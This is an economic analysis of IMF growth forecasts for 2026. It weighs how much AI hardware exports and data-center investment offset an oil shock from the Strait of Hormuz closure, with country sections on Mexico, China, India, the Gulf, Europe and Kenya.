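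Server exports add little to Mexican GDP because imported parts make up most of a server's price. If a Mexican plant imports chips, memory and circuit boards for $95 and exports the finished server for $100, Mexican GDP rises by $5. The Swiss bank UBS estimates that Mexican makers of computers and electronics import more than 95 percent of their inputs (Mexico News Daily, *Mexico in Numbers*, 2026). An official in the state of Chihuahua considered 3 to 7 percent Mexican content a realistic aim for servers, compared with 39 percent for cars. By those figures, $100 of car exports adds six to thirteen times as much to GDP as $100 of server exports.

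High chip prices widen the gap between exports and income. If memory becomes $20 more expensive and the manufacturer passes on the cost, the server's price rises from $100 to $120, but the plant's spending on parts also rises, from $95 to $115. Mexico's exports grow 20 percent and its income does not change. The gain goes to the memory maker, probably in South Korea.

Mexico's imports from Taiwan tripled to $43.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Mexico rivals Taiwan in server shipments but is not among the four largest net exporters of AI hardware, because net exports exclude the value of imported parts like these.

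Official data suggest that the Mexican share of a computer's value was higher than 5 percent before the boom. According to the national statistics office, exports by global manufacturers contained 3.65 trillion pesos of Mexican value in 2024, and computers accounted for 3.8 percent of that, or about $7.6 billion (INEGI's *Valor Agregado de Exportación de la Manufactura Global (VAEMG)* (2025)). Banco BASE, a Mexican bank, reports that computer exports rose 145 percent in 2025 to $85.4 billion, which implies about $35 billion in 2024. The Mexican share would then have been roughly a fifth, although the two sources may define computers differently. It has probably fallen since, because the imported chips in an AI server cost far more than those in an office computer, while the server takes little more work to assemble.

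These shares give a rough range for the effect on growth. If server exports in the first half of 2026 were double their level a year earlier, they rose by about $30 billion. This would add $1.5 billion, or 0.15 percent, to a half-year GDP of around $1 trillion if Mexican content were 5 percent, and 0.6 percent if it were 20 percent. The lower figure is probably closer to the actual effect, for the reason just given.

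The plants also employ few people because they rely heavily on machines. When a Taiwanese company owns one, the plant's profit counts toward Mexican GDP but belongs to shareholders abroad.

Mexico's forecast has mostly followed other factors. In April, IMF staff expected a mild recovery from a year of budget cuts, high interest rates and trade tensions, according to Mexico News Daily's *IMF lifts Mexico’s growth forecast up a tick, while reducing global expectations* (2026). They cut the 2026 forecast by 0.4 percentage point in July and restored 0.3 in October. The 2027 forecast fell both times, from 2.2 percent to 1.9 and then 1.8. El Economista's *FMI* (2026) reported that the 1.8 percent forecast depends on continued exports to AI supply chains and steadier investment.

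BNP Paribas' *Mexico* (2026) describes the country's AI industry as mainly a low value-added assembly platform whose prospects also depend on the review of the trade agreement between Mexico, the United States and Canada. If negotiators required more North American parts, server makers would face greater difficulty than carmakers.

Expensive oil costs Mexico relatively little. Mexico exports crude and imports gasoline, diesel and natural gas. Its petroleum trade deficit was only $10 billion in 2024, according to INEGI's *Boletín de indicador 166/25* (2025). If all those prices rose by 41 percent, the deficit would grow by $4 billion, or 0.2 percent of GDP. Most of its imported natural gas comes by pipeline from the United States, where prices have barely risen.

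But Mexico has not had an oil windfall either. In July its crude sold for $75.12 a barrel, up about $12 from a year earlier, while export volume fell from 692,000 to 510,000 barrels a day (INEGI's *Balanza Comercial de Mercancías de México (BCMM)* (2026)). Daily export revenue fell by about 12 percent. Some of the crude no longer exported may have gone to Mexican refineries, which would reduce the need for imported fuel.

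### China: exports, public works and cautious consumers

China's economy grew at an annualized rate of 8.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, by the IMF's estimate. The IMF named public infrastructure first among the causes, ahead of high-tech manufacturing and exports, so the AI boom does not appear to be the main one. The IMF also noted that consumption was soft.

China's government had brought much of its infrastructure spending forward from later in the year. Starting a railroad in February instead of August raises growth in the first quarter and lowers it in the third, but changes little over the whole year. The IMF's July projections put the country's output at the end of 2026 only 4.0 percent above its level a year earlier. After such a fast first quarter, growth in the other three quarters would have to average about 2.7 percent annualized.

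As in the United States, much of the spending on data centers goes on imported chips, which support growth in Taiwan and South Korea instead. Chinese factories now sell very few servers to American data centers. China supplied 60.4 percent of US purchases of computer equipment in 2017 but 2 percent in the first half of 2026, Mexico News Daily reported. Chinese factories can still benefit indirectly, by selling parts to assemblers elsewhere in Asia or by making power equipment. *IMF lowers global growth estimate for this year* (2026), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, includes transformers among the products in demand because of AI. The customs codes the IMF uses for AI hardware leave out transformers, so net trade in hardware understates what China gains.

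Most Chinese exports have no close connection with AI. China's goods trade surplus had already reached a record $1.2 trillion in 2025, or 6 percent of GDP, as exporters sold more to other Asian countries and less to the United States, according to the IMF. The high-tech boom also includes electric cars, so strong technology exports are weak evidence of an AI effect unless the figures separate servers and chips from other products.

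Weak consumer spending is holding back China's growth. Households have been cautious since a long property crisis began, and exports and public works have made up for some of the shortfall. IANS's *IMF cuts China's growth forecast to 4.5 pc amid weak demand* (2026) attributes the October cut to this weakness. The New Indian Express's *IMF cuts China's 2026 economic growth forecast to 4.5%* (2026), an AFP report, also cites energy prices. China imports about 4 billion barrels of crude a year, which cost roughly $110 billion more at the IMF's 2026 price, an increase equal to 0.6 percent of GDP.

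The IMF doesn't make clear why it cut the forecast. In October it cited higher oil prices, uncertainty and structural headwinds, in almost the same words it had used in July for a forecast of 4.6 percent. The cut probably reflects a higher assumed oil price and the end of the early boost from infrastructure. It is also small enough that rounding may explain part of it.

Georgieva estimates that the AI boom adds 0.2 to 0.8 percentage point to growth in emerging Asia. If that range applies to China, AI accounts for less than a fifth of the 4.5 percent growth the IMF expects there.

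### India: fast growth without chip exports

India has the fastest growth of any large economy in the IMF's October forecast, and AI hardware contributes almost nothing to it. According to IANS, the report attributes India's growth to resilient domestic demand and strong services activity. Services such as software, finance and retail use little oil relative to their revenue, and India sells most of its output at home.

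India should have been one of the countries hit hardest by the war because it imports nearly all its oil, about 1.8 billion barrels of crude a year. At the IMF's prices, that crude costs about $50 billion more in 2026 than in 2025. The increase equals 1.2 percent of GDP, twice the share in China. Indian refiners recover some of this by exporting diesel and gasoline. The IMF warns that energy importers outside the technology supply chain face the hardest combination of costs and weak demand, but it did not include India among the emerging economies in this position whose medium-term prospects had worsened.

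IMF staff attributed the October upgrade to India's sustained momentum and signs that it can grow faster in the long run, thanks to a young population, a large domestic market and continuing reforms. These are reasons to expect high growth in most years, not new developments in 2026 that offset the effect of expensive oil. India grew 7.7 percent in the fiscal year that ended in March, so even the higher forecast implies a slowdown of 0.7 percentage point.

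The IMF publishes India's growth forecasts for both fiscal and calendar years, which can make comparisons misleading. In October it forecast 7.0 percent for the fiscal year, 0.6 point above its July forecast of 6.4 percent for the same year. But its July forecast for calendar 2026, which includes two months before the war, was also 7.0 percent, so comparing that figure with October's would wrongly suggest that the forecast had not changed.

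### How much of world growth comes from China and India

The table multiplies the October growth forecasts by the purchasing-power weights for 2025 in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The weights of the smaller Asian economies are estimates, and Thailand's growth forecast is from July. The last column shows how much the change in each forecast since April has moved the world total.

| | Weight (%) | Contribution to 2026 growth (points) | Share of world growth (%) | Effect of revisions since April (points) |
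|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 19.6 | 0.88 | 28 | +0.02 |
| India | 8.2 | 0.57 | 19 | +0.04 |
| United States | 14.6 | 0.34 | 11 | 0.00 |
| Taiwan and South Korea | 2.6 | 0.16 | 5 | +0.07 |
| Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Mexico | 4.1 | 0.15 | 5 | +0.02 |
| All other economies | 50.9 | 1.00 | 32 | −0.15 |
| **World** | **100** | **3.1** | **100** | **0.0** |

China and India together contribute about 1.46 percentage points of the 3.1 percent world growth, or 47 percent of the total. Nearly all of India's share and most of China's would exist without the AI boom, so AI supports only part of world growth. A large part comes from Indian consumer spending, Chinese public works and exports of ordinary goods.

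At market exchange rates, China accounts for about 17 percent of world GDP and India for 3.5 percent. On that basis, the two would contribute about 1 percentage point of the roughly 2.6 percent world growth, or a little under two-fifths.

The IMF's prewar forecast already included China and India providing much of the world's growth in 2026, so their large share of growth does not mean they contributed much to the offset. Both economies are growing more slowly than last year. China's growth rate falls by 0.5 percentage point and India's by 0.7, which together take about 0.16 point off world growth and account for about two-fifths of its slowdown from 3.5 to 3.1 percent.

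The revisions since April better show what has kept the forecast from falling. Taiwan and South Korea added the most to the world forecast, 0.07 point together, despite their small size. India added 0.04 point, about twice as much as Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Mexico combined, but the IMF does not connect its upgrade with AI hardware.

Between July and October, the IMF cut its growth forecast for emerging and developing economies from 3.8 to 3.7 percent, even though it raised India's by 0.6 percentage point. The small cut to China's forecast explains only a fraction of the decline. Forecasts for the rest of the group, which makes up about a third of the world economy, must have fallen by around 0.3 point on average, though rounding makes this estimate imprecise.

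## Economies with little or no offset: the Gulf, Europe and low-income importers

In October the IMF forecast world growth of 3.1 percent but double-digit contractions in Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar. It also cut Saudi Arabia's forecast by 5 percentage points from July, to a contraction of 3.3 percent, Xinhua reported. The Middle East and North Africa is the only region the IMF expects to shrink, according to *The IMF cuts its 2026 growth forecasts across the Gulf* (Clowes, 2026).

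### The Gulf

The table uses figures from EconoTimes' *IMF Forecasts Double-Digit 2026 GDP Contractions in Four Oil Exporters* (2026), except for Saudi growth in 2027, which comes from Asharq Al-Awsat's *IMF Forecasts Saudi Economy to Grow 7.9% in 2027* (2026). The last column compounds the two October growth rates.

| IMF growth forecast (%) | 2026, April | 2026, October | 2027, October | Output in 2027 compared with 2025 |
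|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | −0.6 | −16.7 | 17.1 | −2.5 |
| Iraq | −6.8 | −16.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 |
| Qatar | −8.6 | −15.6 | 18.8 | +0.3 |
| Bahrain | −0.5 | −11.3 | 13.9 | +1.0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.1 | −3.3 | 7.9 | +4.3 |

Export routes explain much of the difference between Saudi Arabia and the others. Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain have coasts only on the Persian Gulf, so their tankers have to pass through the strait. Iraq has a pipeline to Turkey but loads most of its crude near Basra, at the head of the Gulf. When tankers stop leaving, a producer fills its storage tanks and then has to close wells. Qatar has to cut production even sooner, because its main export is liquefied gas, which needs refrigerated tanks. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can send part of their crude by pipeline to ports outside the strait. The IMF expects the Emirates' economy to shrink by 3.9 percent, about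 as much as Saudi Arabia's.

Bahrain's exposure is less obvious because oil and gas production makes up only about a seventh of its economy. But it also refines Saudi crude and smelts aluminum, and it exports the refined products and the metal by sea. EconoTimes reported that the IMF, in remarks to Gulf finance ministers on 1 October, listed reduced trade, damaged energy facilities and weaker business confidence among the war's effects. All three can hurt an economy that produces little oil.

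The IMF probably cut Saudi Arabia's forecast so much between July and October because it pushed back the date when it assumed the strait would reopen. The pipeline route isn't safe either. According to Al-Monitor, an oil facility south of Riyadh was on fire three days before the October report came out, too late to affect the forecast, and Yemen's Houthis claimed responsibility for the strike.

Higher oil prices raise Gulf oil exporters' income but do not soften the fall in their real GDP. At the IMF's average prices, a country earns as much from oil in 2026 as in 2025 if it exports 71 percent of its usual volume. Saudi Arabia may well export that much. *From war shock to comeback* (Salman 2026) reports that the IMF thinks Saudi Arabia and the Emirates have large enough financial reserves to spend more or tax less for a while. Iraq, which pays for most of its budget with oil revenue, has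 less in reserve.

The rapid growth forecast for 2027 would mostly restore lost output. After shrinking by 16.7 percent in 2026, Kuwait's economy would need to grow by 20 percent to return to its 2025 size, and the IMF forecasts less than that. The recovery depends on the strait reopening. However, Gulf exports had regained much of their lost volume by November. If that continues, the 2026 contraction could be smaller than the IMF expects, which would also make the 2027 rebound smaller.

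The IMF forecasts that the combined economy of the six Gulf Cooperation Council members will shrink 4.8 percent in 2026 and grow 9.1 percent in 2027, Salman reported. In April it had forecast 2 percent growth for 2026. These countries make up only about 2 percent of the world economy, but the 6.8-point downgrade takes about 0.14 point off world growth, roughly as much as the upgrades for China, India, Taiwan, South Korea, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Mexico added.

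AI investment can offset little of a loss this large. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are building data centers, but they import the chips, so their GDP gains mainly from construction.

Energy importers in the region are doing better than the oil exporters. For both groups combined, the IMF forecasts that the economy of the Middle East, North Africa and Pakistan will contract by 1.3 percent in 2026 and then grow by 6.6 percent, according to Gulf Times' *Middle East, North Africa and Pakistan GDP to contract 1.3% in 2026* (2026).

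### Energy exporters outside the war zone

An oil producer with open sea routes gains even without an AI boom, because it sells its usual volume at a much higher price. Nigeria, for example, pumps about 1.5 million barrels of crude a day. At the IMF's prices, a year's production is worth about $15 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, or roughly 5 percent of Nigerian GDP.

Yet in July the IMF expected Nigeria to grow 4.1 percent in 2026, unchanged from its April forecast and only 0.1 point more than in 2025. A higher oil price, like a higher price for South Korea's memory chips, adds to real GDP only once someone spends the extra income at home or drills new wells. The IMF advises governments to save such windfalls, which makes sense for their finances but delays any boost to growth.

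The gain can also fail to reach most of the population. In Nigeria, farmers have no oil to sell but pay more for fuel and fertilizer. IMF staff expected higher prices for essentials to worsen poverty and hunger there, even though the country as a whole was earning more.

Other exporters benefited from expensive oil but still had weak growth forecasts. Higher export revenue gave Russia "partial relief", in the words of the July update, but the IMF still forecast growth of only 1.1 percent. It cut Canada's forecast by 0.4 percentage point, also to 1.1 percent, because slower population growth, weak investment and uncertainty about trade outweighed the better terms of trade.

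### The euro area, the United Kingdom and Japan

The euro area, Britain and Japan import much of their energy and lack chip exports on the scale of Taiwan's or South Korea's to help pay for it. The table combines the IMF's January and July updates with its October figures, which *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026) compares with April's.

| Growth (%) | 2025 | 2026, January | 2026, April | 2026, July | 2026, October |
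|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| United Kingdom | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Japan | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The IMF's growth forecasts for Britain and Japan are back where they were before the war, and the euro area's is only 0.2 percentage point lower. The IMF already expected these economies to grow slowly in January, so the war explains only a small part of their slow growth, at least in 2026. For 2027, the IMF forecasts growth of 1.2 percent in both the euro area and Britain, where it expects energy prices and high long-term interest rates to hold back consumption and investment.

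Ireland was a large part of the reason for July's cut to the euro area growth forecast. American drug and technology companies record so much production there that Irish GDP can swing sharply when they change their plans, with little effect on Irish jobs. Ireland makes up nearly 4 percent of the euro area's economy, so a 5 percent fall in Irish GDP would lower the euro area's by almost 0.2 percent. IMF staff also cited weak consumer confidence and expensive energy, and saw soft growth elsewhere in the currency area. But an Irish swing can reverse within a few months, so neither July's cut nor October's increase is good evidence of how factories in Germany or Italy are doing.

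Exports helped both Germany and Japan early in the war. In the first quarter Germany's economy grew at an annualized rate of 1.4 percent, twice the IMF's forecast, and Japan's grew 1.8 percent. Governments also reduced the effect on households. The IMF expects fiscal support to protect Japan from part of the rise in energy prices, as it did in July.

Some companies in these economies benefit greatly from AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Siemens Energy in Germany and Schneider Electric in France sell power equipment to data centers. In Japan, Tokyo Electron makes chipmaking machines, Advantest makes equipment for testing finished chips, and Shin-Etsu Chemical supplies silicon wafers. Arm, Britain's best-known beneficiary, licenses processor designs to chip companies. Its income counts as services exports, so it does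 not appear in customs data on AI hardware.

These companies are too small to change a large economy's growth rate much. ASML's sales in 2025 were about €33 billion. If they rose by a quarter, and half the increase was value added inside the euro area, they would add about €4 billion to a €16 trillion economy, or 0.03 percent. The euro area spends roughly 2 percent of its GDP on imported energy, so a 30 percent price rise costs it about 0.6 percent of GDP. Offsetting that would take about twenty gains the size of ASML's. In South Korea, by contrast, the gain from chips far exceeded the extra energy bill.

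Japan may also benefit through its stock market, which the IMF counts among those with a large exposure to AI. But Japanese households keep about half of their financial wealth in cash and bank deposits, so rising share prices probably affect their spending less than they do in the United States.

### Low-income importers: from fuel to food and debt

Oil importers with little part in the AI boom have the weakest prospects, and Tenreyro said this group includes many low-income and fragile countries, ThaiPublica reported. Many of them have no refinery, so they have to buy gasoline and diesel rather than crude. According to Al-Monitor, refined fuels cost 70 to 95 percent more in October than before the war, a much larger rise than for crude.

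Fertilizer prices tend to follow energy prices because factories make nitrogen fertilizer from natural gas. The Gulf is a major exporter of both. In July the IMF projected that fertilizer prices would rise 26 percent in 2026 and food prices 8 percent. Part of the effect on food comes later, because farmers who cannot afford the usual amount of fertilizer harvest less at the end of the season. Food can therefore become more expensive after fuel prices have started to fall. IMF staff were most worried about South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, where small farmers grow most of the food and cannot outbid buyers in richer countries.

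An 8 percent rise in food prices hurts poor households much more than rich ones. A family that spends half its income on food loses 4 percent of its purchasing power, while one that spends 15 percent loses 1.2 percent.

Kenya is a useful example because it has no working refinery and, before the war, bought most of its fuel under contracts with state-owned Saudi and Emirati companies. The table applies the IMF's price projections to rough figures for Kenya's normal imports. It assumes that fuel prices rise by 41 percent, as much as crude, and that Kenyans buy as much as usual.

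| Kenya | Usual imports ($ billion a year) | Price rise (%) | Extra cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 4.0 | 41 | 1.6 |
| Food | 2.5 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Fertilizer | 0.3 | 26 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **6.8** | | **1.9** |

The extra $1.9 billion is about 1.4 percent of Kenyan GDP. If fuel prices rose by 70 percent, the low end of October's range for refined products, and stayed there for a full year, the extra cost would be $3.1 billion, or 2.3 percent of GDP.

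Kenyan importers must pay these bills in dollars. The country earns dollars from tea, flowers, tourism and money sent home by Kenyans abroad, and higher oil prices don't increase any of these earnings. The central bank can sell some of its dollar reserves for a while, but otherwise the shilling weakens. If the dollar then cost 10 percent more in shillings, fuel would cost Kenyans 55 percent more instead of 41 percent more.

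A weaker shilling also raises Kenya's public debt relative to GDP. The government owes foreign lenders roughly 30 percent of GDP, mostly in foreign currencies. If the dollar cost 10 percent more in shillings, that debt would rise to 33 percent of GDP. The increase is twice the extra import bill, though Kenya would pay it over many years.

The government could hold down prices at the pump. Paying half of the extra cost of fuel would cost it about $0.8 billion, or 0.6 percent of GDP. Interest already takes about a third of its revenue, and borrowing more is expensive. Raising taxes is politically dangerous, and in 2024 deadly protests forced the government to withdraw a package of tax increases. The IMF warned in July that food and energy prices could set off unrest, particularly in vulnerable African economies and in countries with upcoming elections.

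Kenya has almost no AI hardware exports to offset the energy shock, and the AI boom may even make phones and computers more expensive there. The rapid rise in memory chip prices has reportedly begun to affect the prices of goods in some advanced economies, and the devices Kenyans buy contain the same chips.

Other pressures make the shock harder to absorb. Rich countries are cutting aid, which pays for health care and schools in many low-income countries. In July IMF staff also pointed to an Ebola emergency and an unusually strong El Niño, which can bring droughts and floods. Lawder reported in October that rising debt was leaving more countries vulnerable.

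Loans can cover an import bill, but they add to debt. In April the IMF (2026) listed its lending programs in and around the Middle East, including $8.1 billion for Egypt, $7.2 billion for Pakistan and $1.2 billion for Jordan, and said it was ready to lend more. These three countries are not among the poorest, but like the poorest importers they buy energy from abroad and have little room in their budgets.

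Most of this damage does not show up in growth figures. In July the IMF forecast that low-income developing countries as a group would grow 4.8 percent in 2026, the same rate as in 2025 and as in its April forecast. The group includes Nigeria, whose oil income rises with the oil price. Real GDP also leaves out the direct cost of an import bill like Kenya's. In many of these countries the population grows by more than 2 percent a year, so nearly half of 4.8 percent growth is needed just to keep output per person from falling.

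### How the IMF measures the split

The IMF's October report says growth is "being reallocated across countries", according to Associated Press' *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). As evidence, the IMF cites that 32 economies account for 95 percent of world growth, down from 54 in April, and that it lowered its forecasts for roughly 47 percent of economies.

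The IMF presumably gets the first number by multiplying each economy's growth rate by its weight in the world economy, ranking the results from largest to smallest, and adding them until they reach 95 percent of world growth. A contraction in any economy lowers world growth, which oddly means that fewer economies are needed to reach 95 percent of it.

Suppose ten economies contribute 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 point to world growth of 3.1 percent. The target is 2.95 points, and the top seven are needed to reach it. Now an eleventh economy, which had not been growing, shrinks and subtracts 0.2 point. World growth falls to 2.9 percent, the target falls to 2.76 points, and the top five are enough. The count drops from seven to five even though the ten growing economies contribute the same amounts as before.

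The Gulf contractions probably account for much of the drop from 54 to 32. With approximate weights, Iran, Iraq and the five other shrinking Gulf economies subtract about 0.23 point from world growth in the October forecast, compared with about 0.09 in April. World growth was 3.1 percent in both forecasts, so growing economies had to contribute 0.14 point more in October. Economies near the bottom of the list contribute about 0.01 point each. If most of the extra growth came from economies near the top, as it did in India, Taiwan and South Korea, a dozen or so small economies could drop off the list even if their own forecasts had not changed.

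A count of 32 is less extreme than it sounds, because a few large economies dominate world output even in an ordinary year. If every economy grew at the same rate, about 65 of the more than 190 would produce 95 percent of world growth, not far above April's count of 54. The 32 include China and India, so they probably contain well over half of the world's people. The count should rise again in 2027 if the Gulf recovers, even if the gains from AI spread no further.

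The share of downgraded economies has the opposite weakness, since it does not reflect the size of the economy or of the downgrade. A small island counts as much as China, and Kuwait's downgrade of 16.1 points counts as much as a cut of 0.1 point elsewhere. The 47 percent share also means that the IMF raised or kept its forecasts for slightly more than half of all economies.

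## What growth would have been without AI investment

Without AI, Taiwan would clearly have grown more slowly in 2026, and India would have grown at about the same rate. For the world as a whole, the answer depends on the counterfactual.

In a no-boom counterfactual, companies spend no more on AI in 2026 than they did in 2025. Growth in 2026 is then about the same as if the boom had never begun, because output without the boom would have been lower in both years, and the growth rate loses only the increase in AI spending from one year to the next. A sudden stop in spending would reduce growth far more. If companies had spent $1.5 trillion on AI in 2025 and nothing in 2026, world output would have fallen by more than 1 percent before any knock-on effects, but that would measure the effect of a crash.

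A no-surprise counterfactual assumes that AI spending grows only as much as the IMF's country teams expected in February 2026, when they prepared the preconflict forecast. This is the stricter test because it excludes from the offset any growth that the IMF already expected.

The IMF does not appear to have published a figure for either counterfactual. The contents pages of its October report list no table or chart of growth without AI. ThaiPublica reported that Tenreyro quoted a figure of 2.5 percent, but that figure excludes the adjustments in energy markets and includes all the AI investment. Any estimate has to combine other published numbers.

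### The IMF's energy arithmetic

By the IMF's estimates, closing the Strait of Hormuz takes 0.9 percentage point off world growth in 2026, and the adjustments in energy markets give back 0.6:

3.4 − 0.9 + 0.6 = 3.1

The sum has no term for AI, even though the IMF credits AI investment with offsetting part of the damage, because the starting growth rate of 3.4 percent already includes that investment. Xinhua's summary of the October report gives the loss before and after the adjustments but no starting rate, so the 3.4 percent comes from working backward. It could be the preconflict forecast or a simulation of the October baseline with the strait open, but both include AI investment.

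The IMF's figures still provide some evidence about the no-surprise counterfactual. October's forecast is 0.3 point below the preconflict forecast, and the closure lowers growth by 0.3 point after the adjustments. Everything else that changed between February and October, including unexpected AI investment, must therefore add up to about zero. Because the IMF rounds all three figures, the true total could be anywhere from −0.15 to +0.15 point. AI could have added more than that only if other news, such as higher interest rates or weak Chinese consumption, lowered growth by a similar amount.

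The result is quite different with an earlier starting date. In October 2025, the IMF expected the world economy to grow 3.1 percent in 2026, and in January it raised that forecast to 3.3 percent. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk* attributes the January forecast to stronger investment in technology and AI, especially in North America and Asia, and to easing tariff pressure. The Express Tribune's *IMF forecasts 2026 global GDP growth at 3.3%* gives much the same reasons.

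By October 2026 the forecast was back at 3.1 percent, the same as a year earlier. Other developments must therefore have added about 0.3 point, offsetting the remaining energy loss of 0.3 point. Georgieva made this comparison with the year-earlier forecast when she described two opposing forces. But lower US tariffs and stronger growth than expected at the end of 2025 contributed to the offset along with AI.

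### Comparing groups of countries

If AI investment offset the energy shock, economies that sell AI hardware should have done better than similar economies that don't. They did in the first quarter, when growth in the four largest net exporters of this hardware beat the IMF's April forecasts while growth in the rest of the world fell short.

The gap of 4.7 percentage points between the two groups is an annualized rate for a single quarter. Growing 4.7 points faster for three months leaves an economy's output about 1.2 percent higher. If output stays that much higher for the rest of the year, annual growth is about 1.2 points higher. The four exporters have a weight of about 4 percent in world growth, so this adds only about 0.05 point to it.

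The rest of the world is also a poor control group. It includes the United States and China, which buy most of the hardware, and Vietnam and Mexico, which assemble some of it. Any benefit these countries get from AI narrows the gap. The group also includes the Gulf, where the war did the most damage, and this widens the gap.

In July, IMF staff made a better comparison. They sorted economies into six groups by energy trade, hardware exports and exposure to the war, weighted each country by size, and measured how much the combined forecasts for 2026 and 2027 had changed since January. Forecasts had risen for some energy exporters and for economies closely tied to the technology supply chain, even those that got their energy through the strait, but had fallen for commodity importers with little to gain from AI. Expensive energy hurt South Korea and Taiwan as it did other importers, so chips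 are the obvious reason for their upgrades.

According to the April IMF report, the war had lowered 2026 growth by 0.2 point in advanced economies and 0.3 point in emerging and developing ones, which puts their preconflict forecasts at about 2.0 and 4.2 percent. The October forecast for advanced economies as a group, 2.1 percent, is slightly above the preconflict figure, while the forecast for emerging and developing economies, 3.7 percent, is half a point below it.

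The Gulf explains most of the difference, rather than AI. In the October forecast, the seven shrinking Gulf economies take about 0.23 point off world growth. Before the war, the IMF expected the Middle East and North Africa to grow 3.9 percent. If the seven had grown a little more slowly than that, they would have added about 0.1 point to world growth. That is a swing of roughly a third of a point, about as large as the gap between the preconflict and October forecasts for the world.

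Outside the Gulf, the IMF now expects roughly the growth it expected before the war. Expensive fuel must have slowed growth in energy-importing countries, so other developments made up for it. These include unexpected AI investment, extra income for energy exporters outside the war zone, government support, and India's strong domestic demand.

### Adding up the contributions

The IMF's upgrades for hardware exporters give a direct estimate of the unexpected growth from AI. Since April, they have added about 0.09 percentage point to projected world growth, or 0.07 at market exchange rates. Taiwan accounts for more than half of this and South Korea for only 0.02 point. The rest comes from Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Mexico.

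This estimate slightly understates the effect of AI because, without the extra hardware sales, higher oil prices would presumably have lowered these forecasts. The five Asian exporters make up about 5 percent of the world economy. If their forecasts would otherwise have fallen by half a point, AI's contribution rises by 0.03 point, to a little over 0.1 point.

Some of the surprise may also have come before April. Despite the war, the IMF raised its growth forecast for advanced economies outside the Group of Seven and the euro area by 0.6 point between January and April. This group, which includes South Korea and Taiwan, makes up about 7 percent of the world economy, so the upgrade added about 0.04 point to the global forecast. Part of the upgrade reflects data that the country teams already had in February, and part is unrelated to AI.

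The United States adds nothing to this sum because its forecast stayed at 2.3 percent. American companies may well have spent more on AI than the IMF expected, but if they did, imports or weaker spending elsewhere offset it in the forecast.

Growth without the AI boom is each country's growth in 2026 minus AI's whole contribution to it. Nobody has measured that contribution consistently across countries, so the table uses a low and a high assumption for each economy. The American figures are Furman's average for data centers and the IMF's estimate for 2025. For China and Southeast Asia, the table uses Georgieva's range of 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points for emerging Asia. Taiwan's figures assume growth of about 3 to 6 percent without the boom. The high figure for South Korea assumes that chips both made up for the energy shock and raised growth above its usual rate of about 2 percent.

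| | AI's contribution to national growth (points) | Purchasing-power weight (%) | Effect on world growth (points) | Market-rate weight (%) | Effect on world growth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.1–0.5 | 14.6 | 0.01–0.07 | 26 | 0.03–0.13 |
| Taiwan | 5–8 | 0.9 | 0.05–0.07 | 0.8 | 0.04–0.06 |
| South Korea | 0.5–2 | 1.7 | 0.01–0.03 | 1.6 | 0.01–0.03 |
| China | 0.2–0.8 | 19.6 | 0.04–0.16 | 17 | 0.03–0.14 |
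| Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam | 0.2–0.8 | 2.4 | 0.00–0.02 | 1.3 | 0.00–0.01 |
| **Total** | | | **0.11–0.35** | | **0.11–0.37** |

The totals are almost the same with either set of weights, because market exchange rates increase the weight of the United States but reduce China's and Taiwan's. The choice of weights has more effect on the ranking of countries.

China matters most to the high estimate, providing nearly half of it at purchasing-power weights. Oxford Economics' *Who exactly benefits from the US AI data centre boom?* (2026) gives some support for a large Chinese effect. It traced American data center spending through input-output tables and found the largest effects abroad in China, Taiwan, South Korea, Vietnam and Mexico. But the method can count income that memory makers kept as going to assemblers and parts suppliers, and China now sells the United States few finished servers.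 If AI adds only 0.2 point to Chinese growth, the high estimate falls to about 0.23 point.

The table leaves out Japan, Europe, Mexico and Singapore. Including their chipmaking machines, power equipment and server assembly would raise both totals, but probably by only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

Furman's spending figures can be used to check the table's range without relying on the American import share, because imported servers still count toward world GDP. By those figures, AI spending has risen above its earlier trend by about 0.6 percent of American GDP a year. The United States makes up 26 percent of the world economy at market exchange rates, so this spending adds about 0.16 point to world growth. If American companies do half of the world's AI investment, which is only a guess, the total would be about 0.3 point, in the upper half of the table's range. Subtracting the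 effect of higher chip prices would lower this estimate.

The World Trade Organization estimates that AI goods provided almost half of the growth in world goods trade. This estimate doesn't show AI's share of GDP growth, because trade values include double counting and price increases.

### What the IMF's models suggest

Jackson simulated 2025 with the IMF's GIMF model, starting with the tariffs, trade uncertainty and government spending plans known in April. He then added later news, which included AI investment but also a weaker dollar and purchases brought forward to beat the tariffs.

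Tariffs account for about a quarter of the 0.6 percentage point that the later news added to world growth, which leaves about 0.45 point for financial conditions, fiscal policy and AI investment together. The IMF shows AI's share as a bar on a chart but does not give its value. If the three contributed equally, AI added 0.15 point, but the published numbers establish only that it added no more than about 0.45 point.

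AI added 0.5 percentage point to American growth in 2025, which equals about 0.07 point of world growth at purchasing-power weights, not counting any benefit to Asian suppliers. Another simulation in the April report shows that this benefit can be larger than the American effect.

In that simulation, IMF economists assumed that investors and companies lose faith in the productivity gains they expect from AI. Technology investment then falls enough to undo its recent increase, and total American investment drops 3 percent below the reference forecast in 2026. Because so much of the lost spending would have gone to imports, American GDP is only 0.3 percent lower in 2026 and 0.6 percent lower in 2027. Over the two years, output is 0.2 to 0.4 percent lower in China, Japan and emerging Asia, and 0.2 to 0.3 percent lower worldwide.

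This is the closest the IMF comes to estimating growth without the AI boom. The shock is also about the right size. Investment makes up a little over a fifth of American GDP, so a 3 percent fall in investment equals about 0.6 percent of GDP. Furman estimates that AI spending has risen above trend by that amount in an average year. Subtracting 0.2 or 0.3 point from October's baseline gives world growth of 2.8 or 2.9 percent in 2026.

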